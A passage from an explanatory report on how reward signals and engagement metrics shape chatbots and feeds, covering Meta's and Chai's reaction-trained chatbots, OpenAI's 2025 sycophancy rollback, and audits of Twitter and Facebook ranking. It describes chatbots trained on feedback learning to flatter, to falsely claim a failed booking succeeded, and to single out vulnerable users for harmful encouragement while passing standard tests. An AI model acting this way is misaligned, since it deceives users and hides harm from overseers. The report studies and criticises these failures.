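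Because of that penalty, the absolute size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. Multiplying all the reward weights by a hundred would change nothing in a feed, but here it makes the penalty a hundred times weaker by comparison. If training fully maximises R, each answer's probability ends up proportional to its original probability times e^(s/β), where s is its weighted score before the penalty. Suppose the starting model flatters the user half the time and corrects them the other half, and the flattering answer scores 1 point more. With the same reward weights, the trained model flatters 2.7 times as often as it corrects if β is 1, and 55 times as often if β is 0.25. Some training methods rescale the scores first, which changes the arithmetic, but β is still a separate choice that a list of weights leaves out.

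A weight also means little without the spread of its signal, which is how much the scores typically vary between answers to the same prompt. Take two invented signals:

| Signal | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| User approval | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Suppose an answer that corrects the user's mistake scores 0.2 above average for accuracy and 2.0 below average for approval. Its total is 0.2 − (0.2 × 2.0) = −0.2. Another answer agrees with the mistake and has the opposite scores, for a total of +0.2. Training favours the second answer even though accuracy has five times the weight of approval. If the two signals vary independently, approval accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the total.

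The same problem affects league tables of universities and countries. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of each of the other two, publications explain 78 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and teaching and administration explain 11 per cent each. (The paper prints 1.6 per cent for these two, which must be a slip because the three shares have to add up to 100.) Giving all three scores the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each is nearly three times as important as publications by the paper's measure.

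Reward signals overlap in this way too. Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation both correlated strongly with their preference model. In Han and colleagues' experiment, predicted hearts tended to rise with helpfulness and fall with safety, so adding weight to hearts also adds some weight to whatever makes an answer seem helpful and takes some away from safety.

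That experiment also shows how a reader could misuse a correct table of weights. The helpfulness model gave the baseline version an average score of 1.53, while the average predicted chance of a heart was 0.022. A probability with an average that low cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.15, so if Meta had added the weighted scores together, hearts would probably have had very little influence at a weight of 0.3. They had a large influence because Meta gave each reward model its own set of prompts and, for each prompt, picked the best of four answers, a choice that doesn't depend on the units of the score. The weights therefore probably set how much each group of prompts counted in training.

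Some newer methods divide each signal by its own spread before applying the weights, an approach that comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA. *Decomposer* (2026), on a model that turns musical scores into programs, explains that signals with high variance can otherwise dominate, whatever weights the developer intended. A disclosure should therefore state whether the developer rescaled the signals before weighting them.

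Even after rescaling, a weight may not have the effect its author expects. The NVIDIA team trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. It then lowered the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75 and 0.5, which should have let the model write more. On a set of hard competition problems, the share of answers over the limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and in a similar run the model was earning almost the full length reward after about 100 of 500 training steps. Once every answer to a prompt earns the full length reward, there is no difference between those rewards for the weight to multiply.

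The team had more success when it gave the length reward only to correct answers. With its own method, this change raised accuracy on those problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and made the effects of adjusting the weight more predictable, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Han and colleagues propose a similar fix in which hearts would count only when an answer also scored well for helpfulness. A disclosure of such a system would need to include this condition, because the weight alone would suggest that hearts always count.

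The name of a signal can also mislead. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness. The supportiveness rules rewarded answers that "validate their views", meaning the user's. The researchers then trained a small model on the rules for 20 values and, separately, on rules for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the values and 36.9 per cent with their opposites. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a pleasant-sounding signal can reward flattery, but not how often developers make this mistake.

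### What companies got when they optimised for reactions

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company selected answers during conversations. The chatbot wrote four answers to each message, and a reward model trained on past conversations chose which one to send. The team compared reward models that predicted different reactions, each against the same chatbot without a reward model, over 30 days.

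| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. A company that says it trains for "engagement" could mean longer conversations or more return visits, and a reader would need to know which one the company predicts.

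The paper is rough and still has an "X" in place of several results. It reports that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent, so conversation length depends on more than the quality of the answers. Chai did not test whether people were better off for talking longer or coming back more often. Star ratings were of little use to Chai because 84 per cent of them were the maximum of four stars.

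Meta's experiment used heart reactions in training. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The odds of staying were 8 per cent higher when the share of answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

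The 28 per cent gain in hearts that the team reported at the higher weight is solid, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 37 per cent. The 9.7 per cent gain it reported at the lower weight is much less certain, with an interval of about 0.7 to 19 per cent. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

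Besides saying "bye" too often, both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The rate of safety violations on a set of test prompts rose from 11.4 per cent to 12.8 per cent with the lower weight on hearts and 12.7 per cent with the higher. The weight on safety stayed at 0.3, but its share of the total weight fell from 30 per cent to 23 per cent in the version with the most weight on hearts. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

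Chai and Meta both optimised their chatbots for signs that users were pleased, but Chai's chatbot kept people talking for longer, while Meta's tended to bring conversations to a close. The phrase "trained on user feedback" would describe Meta's chatbot fairly and Chai's only loosely, and it would not help a reader predict either result.

The later work on Meta's characters suggests that the farewells were not an isolated case. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-ups, like hearts, tend to come at the end of a conversation. They also list other biases. Users often ignore a clarifying question and react only to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores long answers above clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score the type of conversation instead of the answer.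 The mood of earlier messages can also affect the score.

Meta still raised engagement while using reactions less directly. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both measures that the company used in its week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in "breadth", which averages how regularly each user engages, and 19.4 per cent in "depth", which is the amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Because depth covers only those users, a version that attracts many occasional users can lower it even if nobody uses the chatbot less. The paper gives formulas for both measures but doesn't define engagement.

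Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7 per cent. With real users, depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta had optimised too hard against one reward model, and afterwards capped such win rates at 65 per cent. The cap limits how a reward model is used, but it does not show up in the weight given to that model.

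Other choices that a weights table would omit also had measurable effects. Taking training prompts from conversations with the latest version of the model, instead of older versions, raised depth by 10.6 per cent. Changing the reinforcement-learning method raised breadth by 1.5 per cent. In another test, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis. The model's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team thinks the model copied the style of earlier messages in the training prompts.

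### When only a few users are easy to manipulate

None of these company experiments shows what happens to a small group of vulnerable users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that question with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because training a chatbot to manipulate real people would be unethical. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. Over several rounds, the researchers used the positive and negative ratings to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety.

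In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users gave it worse ratings when it admitted the failure. In another, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and when all of them rewarded it, the chatbot learned to give it.

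The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. The vulnerable users' descriptions made them easy to identify by hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result held without this hint.

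Such a change would barely affect an average. An auditor who read 100 random conversations from this population would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users.

Adding safety data did little to prevent the behaviour in the therapy chatbot, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. When another AI model was used to remove harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

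The main reason for caution is that the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers, and they admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. We don't learn from the experiment how many real users behave this way or whether any company's chatbot has learned to target them. It still shows that a disclosure of effects should report on vulnerable groups separately, because good results for most users can hide harm to a few.

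### What carries over from feeds

Chatbot developers borrowed part of this approach from feeds. Han and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 paper on recommendations as an inspiration. With both feeds and chatbots, a company weights predicted clicks and uses A/B tests to decide what to release, and the system can learn to get clicks without satisfying users.

Unlike a feed's weights, reward weights act only during training, so changing one means training the chatbot again. Each version in Meta's heart experiment needed 256 high-end processors for one to two days. Even after a developer drops a reward, its effects may persist if a new version learns from answers that an earlier one wrote. Chai's system is closer to a feed, because its reward model chose among finished answers each time a user sent a message.

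A feed also selects posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. Facebook's A/B tests could not show how publishers would adapt to a new ranking once everyone had it. A chatbot has already adapted to its rewards before an A/B test starts, so the test can measure that part of the effect. But publishers' posts are often public, so outsiders can notice when many publishers start writing posts to attract replies. Chatbot conversations are private, so one user cannot know that another gets different advice.

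The effects of reward signals are also harder to separate. A reader who has a feed's weights and predictions can work out how much each signal adds to a post's score, as in the example of a report on X. A chatbot's answer can't be broken down this way, because every signal changed the same parameters during training. Signals can also combine in ways that separate tests miss, as OpenAI found in 2025 when changes that had each looked beneficial on their own produced a flattering model when combined.

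Finally, researchers can see roughly what a social media feed's ranking does by comparing the ranked feed with the same posts in chronological order, but chatbots have no equivalent baseline. A language model without post-training is a poor one because it does not reliably answer questions, and any version that works as an assistant already reflects somebody's choice of examples and rewards. The closest substitute is a version trained identically except for one signal, which outsiders cannot make. They can test the effect of memory, though, by asking the same question with and without a user profile, since that changes only the prompt.

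## Assessing what chatbot developers have said about their reward signals

Most of what outsiders know about a chatbot's reward signals comes from the company that developed it, because they cannot retrain the chatbot with one signal removed to test its effect. OpenAI gave its most detailed account after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused ChatGPT to flatter users. It has since made broader statements about what it optimises ChatGPT for, and newspapers have reported on its internal targets, but these sources don't always agree.

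### How a thumbs-up reward tipped the balance

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*). The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for this investigation. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

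OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not explain what the primary signal measures.

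A new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose a user wants to resign tonight by text message. In a careful answer, the chatbot suggests waiting a day, and in a flattering one, it calls the plan brave. The scores in the table are invented and already weighted. The "second change" could be a batch of newer training prompts on which the primary reward model is worse at distinguishing good advice from bad.

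| Version | Careful answer's lead on the primary signal | Flattering answer's lead on thumbs ratings | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0 | Careful, by 0.60 |
| With the thumbs reward only | 0.60 | 0.30 | Careful, by 0.30 |
| With the second change only | 0.25 | 0 | Careful, by 0.25 |
| With both | 0.25 | 0.30 | Flattering, by 0.05 |

An engineer who tests each change alone sees the careful answer win both times, but the two changes together favour the flattering answer. Three changes make eight possible combinations, including the one with no changes, and each needs its own training run. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments independently, combines them into a single model and evaluates that model before launch, so it had a chance to catch the problem in the finished version.

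### Why the checks before launch missed it

The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

The A/B tests looked good too. OpenAI uses these tests to measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. But training had just rewarded the model for earning good thumbs ratings, so it was likely to do well on a test that counted them, whether its answers had become more useful or only more agreeable. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its feed by MSI, the metric that the feed's ranking was already optimised for. To catch this kind of failure, a company needs at least one measure that it did not also use as a reward.

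OpenAI's hands-on testers could have provided that measure. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought the model felt slightly off, but that this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. Three of the employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than its public post suggests.

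The employees also said that engineers had built many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They said users preferred one of these, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI attributed the launch to positive signals from the users who tried the model, but did not mention return visits.

OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is a fair criticism of this launch, but it doesn't provide a rule for the next one, because testers can be wrong too. Some of these testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about flattery.

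### Putting the four questions to OpenAI's account

OpenAI names only one signal, the thumbs ratings. Otherwise, it lists considerations such as whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, without identifying the signals that measure them. Its statements about the thumbs ratings are also hard to reconcile. In the first post, OpenAI said it uses them to teach its models, but in the second it said the April update added a reward based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, for example to choose training examples.

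Another kind of feedback, users' choices between two answers, may have mattered more. Sam Schechner and colleagues reported in a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, that GPT-4o did so well with users largely because OpenAI had trained it on these choices. According to the article, ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day, and staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". It is the standard reward-model method with users in place of paid annotators.

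Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this feedback showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena (LM Arena in the *Journal*). Engineers kept using the feedback in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

In its May post, OpenAI mentioned side-by-side choices only as something it looks at in A/B tests. It did not say it excluded them from training, so the post doesn't contradict the *Journal*. But if the newspaper's sources are right, anyone who assumed thumbs ratings were the only user feedback in GPT-4o's training was mistaken.

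OpenAI published neither the weight of each signal nor a comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, so readers cannot check its diagnosis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a simpler one in the *Times*. They wrote that the teams that examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. If that was the whole cause, lowering one weight would have fixed the model. On OpenAI's account, the same thumbs reward might have been harmless without the other changes. A developer trying to avoid the mistake would draw different lessons from the two accounts, and only a test of each change alone and in combination could show which is right.

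OpenAI gave the dates of the release and the rollback, and said users were back on an earlier version with "more balanced responses". That version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was among the recent updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. "More balanced" therefore meant more balanced than the version OpenAI had just withdrawn, and GG could still flatter users even though it lacked the reward signal that OpenAI had added in April.

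Different users may also get different models on the same day. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, but after users complained about its colder tone, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI also rerouted some conversations to models it considered safer. A truthful account of one model's training would therefore not have covered every ChatGPT user.

OpenAI said the April model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but it did not say how often, and it published no A/B results. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without the same estimate for April, readers can't tell whether the update made such signs more common. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental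 health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases have no comparison group, and OpenAI says it is unclear how far the chatbot contributed.

The estimate does show how easily an A/B test could miss such people. In a test group of 100,000 users, 0.07 per cent is 70 people. If a new version doubled that number, the 70 extra cases would barely affect the average thumbs rating. To notice the increase, OpenAI would have had to count the cases, but in spring 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

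The closest social media counterpart to this account is Goodrow's 2021 post about YouTube, in which the company explained how a signal works without giving its weight. OpenAI was more open about its decision to launch than Facebook was about how it weighed staff warnings against its metrics, which outsiders learned only because an employee leaked documents.

### Which promises outsiders can check

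In its May post, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations. It also promised to value hands-on testing more, to let some volunteers try updates early, and to announce even subtle changes together with their known limitations. In the first post, it had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

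OpenAI's promise to announce changes is the easiest to check, and the company has kept it at least in part. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) cover new models and an August 2026 update, including copy edits, to its rules for model behaviour.

A promise to block launches is much harder to check, because a version that never comes out leaves no public trace. The *Journal* reported that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 to have more time to improve it. This is not good evidence of a broken promise, because the newspaper did not say that the employees had found a behaviour problem.

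OpenAI said in March 2026 that its evaluations include targeted tests for sycophancy. Such tests help a company notice sycophancy, but they don't remove its cause. According to experts cited by Fortune (2025), flattery was a problem for the whole industry, and fully solving it would probably take substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

### Time spent, return visits and "non-beneficial" use

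OpenAI's main statement on engagement is *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, repeated that reasoning to the *Times*, which reported that the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

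YouTube reasoned similarly in 2012, when it treated longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers. Return visits have one advantage over time spent, because a chatbot can't increase them just by dragging out a conversation. But they don't distinguish a person who comes back for help with spreadsheets from one who depends on the chatbot for reassurance.

OpenAI had evidence that this distinction matters. It and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company that counts every return visit as a success will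 treat these users' heavy use as one of its best results.

In the August statement, OpenAI described what it measures but not what it rewards in training. It said it had "changed how we use feedback" since the April update, but didn't say how. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, comes a little closer to describing the training objective. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to pursue additional goals, such as revenue for the company or avoiding shutdown. These are only examples, but they don't include engagement or time spent. The rule also applies only to the model, not to the people who train it. A chatbot whose training favoured answers that brought people back could still obey the rule by never pushing a paid subscription.

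OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes that section more broadly, as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is the closest OpenAI has come to denying that it trains for engagement. However, the commitment still allows optimising for beneficial time, and measuring time alone can't distinguish an hour of language practice from an hour of flattery. To apply the rule, the company would need another measure of benefit. If it used thumbs ratings or return visits, it would again be relying on the signals that favoured the April update.

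In the same post, OpenAI explained that the Spec contains no training recipe because training methods may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. It called the document "an interface, not an implementation". The absence of reward weights is therefore deliberate, and readers can't infer anything about the weights from it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised Spec on 29 October 2026, with five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Several of its rules concern flattery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. Under the Spec, the model should consider how users might respond after more thought or with more information,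 but should not treat its guess as their decision. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

All this describes the behaviour OpenAI wants. The company says its models do not yet fully match the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods and will share results later. Newsroom America's summary of the update doesn't mention reward signals. Anyone who relies on the March commitment about time-on-site should check that the October text still supports it.

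Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. A disclosure of reward signals has the same problem. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should be both honest and pleasant to use, but readers need to know how much approval the developer will give up for accuracy when the two conflict. A feed's published weights at least show the trade-offs among the feed's own signals.

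The Spec is a statement of goals, like YouTube's promise to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction", but far more detailed. Its dated versions let Mowshowitz compare the new text with the old, as readers can compare X's code releases. But X at least presents its published code as part of the running system, while OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so even the latest version may differ from the model that answers users today.

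### What the press has reported about internal targets

OpenAI began measuring ChatGPT's audience closely in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was controversial because some colleagues did not see why the number of users mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

That October Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The company also wanted a billion weekly users by then but missed that target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

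In December Altman declared a "code red". In a memo that the *Journal* quotes, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example. He also wanted more personalisation, although OpenAI had found that memory sometimes made flattery worse.

Altman's example is hard to reconcile with the promise to favour long-term satisfaction, because visitors to LM Arena choose between two answers on the spot, and OpenAI blamed that sort of short-term feedback for the April update. The company told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. That may well be true, but without a weight or a comparison between versions, outsiders cannot tell how much influence OpenAI considers too much.

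Some evidence suggests that OpenAI accepted a loss of engagement to reduce flattery. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the company "dialed down various engagement knobs" to make its model less sycophantic, and that people then used ChatGPT less. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg rejected a comparable trade-off at Facebook, refusing to launch fixes that materially reduced MSI. The October memo suggests that the lost engagement mattered to OpenAI, but a target for more users doesn't show that the company reversed the fix, since it could have pursued that target with better features or faster answers.

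A usage target does not prove that training rewards usage. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four senses of "maximise", the last of which is a term in the formula itself. Employees describe daily use as a goal for the company and its teams, and OpenAI itself says that it looks at usage patterns in the A/B tests that inform its launches. For the formula, the evidence covers only thumbs ratings, which OpenAI confirmed, and choices between two answers, which the *Journal* reported. Neither newspaper reported that OpenAI trained a model to predict return visits and used its predictions as a reward. But return visits can still shape the chatbot through launch decisions.

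The reports cover topics similar to those in the Facebook leak, but outsiders can check less of the material. Anyone can register to read many of Facebook's internal documents, whereas readers of these articles see only short quotations from memos and Slack messages. Many of the sources are anonymous, and those who had warned about user feedback have a reason to stress that they were right. The *Times* and the *Journal* both quote people inside the company, and both newspapers report that user feedback made GPT-4o more sycophantic and that OpenAI tracked how many people used ChatGPT each day. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* relayed the *Journal*'s account of the December memo, so it doesn't independently confirm that account.

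### Silence and denial

The table compares OpenAI's statements with two papers by Meta researchers on training from user reactions. "Does not say" means that OpenAI did not settle the point in its two posts on sycophancy or its August 2025 statement. The table does not cover Anthropic, Google, xAI or the companion-app companies, so it can't show what they have disclosed.

| Question | OpenAI | Meta |
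|---|---|---|
| Do thumbs ratings serve as a reward? | Says they did in April 2025; does not say whether they still do | Says they do not, for its AI characters |
| Do user reactions enter training in other ways? | Does not say how; the *Journal* reports training on choices between two answers | Says it uses predicted reactions to choose training examples |
| Does training reward time spent? | Says it does not optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site" (March 2026) | Says it does not directly reward predicted continuation of a chat, for its AI characters |
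| Does training reward return visits? | Does not say | Not a reward in either experiment |
| Do user reactions affect launch decisions? | Says they do | Says they do |
| How much does each reward signal count? | Does not say | Gives weights for its experiment with heart reactions |
| What effect did the signal have on users? | Describes it without figures | Gives A/B results, mainly for reactions and engagement |

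Meta looks more open than OpenAI in most rows, but the two companies wrote different kinds of document. Meta's researchers described particular experiments and models to other researchers, and their weights for hearts may not apply to the Meta AI chatbot that people use today. OpenAI was explaining a failure in its main product to the public. Twitter's 2023 release is the closest match for Meta's table of weights, but Twitter presented its numbers as the ones used in its live feed.

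A denial, unlike silence, can also be contradicted by later evidence. The Facebook leak, for instance, contradicted the company's claim that reactions counted "a little more than likes". If OpenAI's training data ever leaked, readers could compare it with the company's commitment on time-on-site, although OpenAI could still argue about which time was beneficial. They could not do the same for return visits, because OpenAI made no statement about them in these posts.

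## Testing a stated objective from behaviour alone

OpenAI's posts did not say whether it rewards return visits, and X has never published the ranking model it uses. Outside researchers can still test how these systems behave, often without the company's permission. Bekavac and Mayer, who audited X's code, point out that such tests can show what a system does but not why.

### Comparing Twitter's ranking with what users wanted

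*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's ranking on 806 American users in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its code. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it.

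The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also favoured tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents (+0.24), and the tweets it selected made readers feel worse about those opponents. Participants judged the tweets' tone themselves, so their own politics could have biased their answers, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

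In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But the users in this study did not say they wanted the political tweets it showed them. If Twitter had claimed that its ranking gave people the political tweets they wanted, this study would have been good evidence against that claim.

The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the participant's opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

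Participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. Both versions rank by what users say they want, so this is another case of one stated goal producing two different feeds. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and half of them came from Twitter's ranking, so neither version shows what a platform could do with its full supply of posts.

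### Switching the algorithm on and off

Ranking influences even a chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, measured this in an experiment they ran without X's help in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

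| Outcome | Effect of switching it on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 11.7%, against 8.0% without the switch | 10.0%, against 9.8% without the switch |

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people still following the accounts they found through the algorithm after they switch it off. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched it on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who never switched. Comparing one person's ranked and chronological feeds on a single day, as Milli and colleagues did, would miss this part of the effect. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently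 to the same posts.

In the experiment, X's algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1 per cent against 14.6) and less than half as many posts from news organisations. X may have favoured conservative posts on purpose, or those posts may have attracted more likes and replies. Conservative authors may also have been more likely to buy a subscription, which at that time multiplied a post's score. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the experiment alone. They would need to see how the algorithm ranks posts.

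### When the ranking changes during the experiment

For the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics chose the research questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. Meta paid for the research and supplied 12 of the co-authors.

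*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users and also found no detectable effect on beliefs (Princeton University, 2023). According to the campaign group Free Press, Meta later cited the research as showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation.

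Gauthier and colleagues caution that finding no effect from switching an algorithm off doesn't rule out that it affected people when they first started using it. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and doing so had no effect on attitudes in their own study either.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found a different problem with the Facebook experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election in early November, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, meant to reduce the visibility of news from untrustworthy sources. These changes altered the ordinary ranking that the control group was supposed to have for much of the study.

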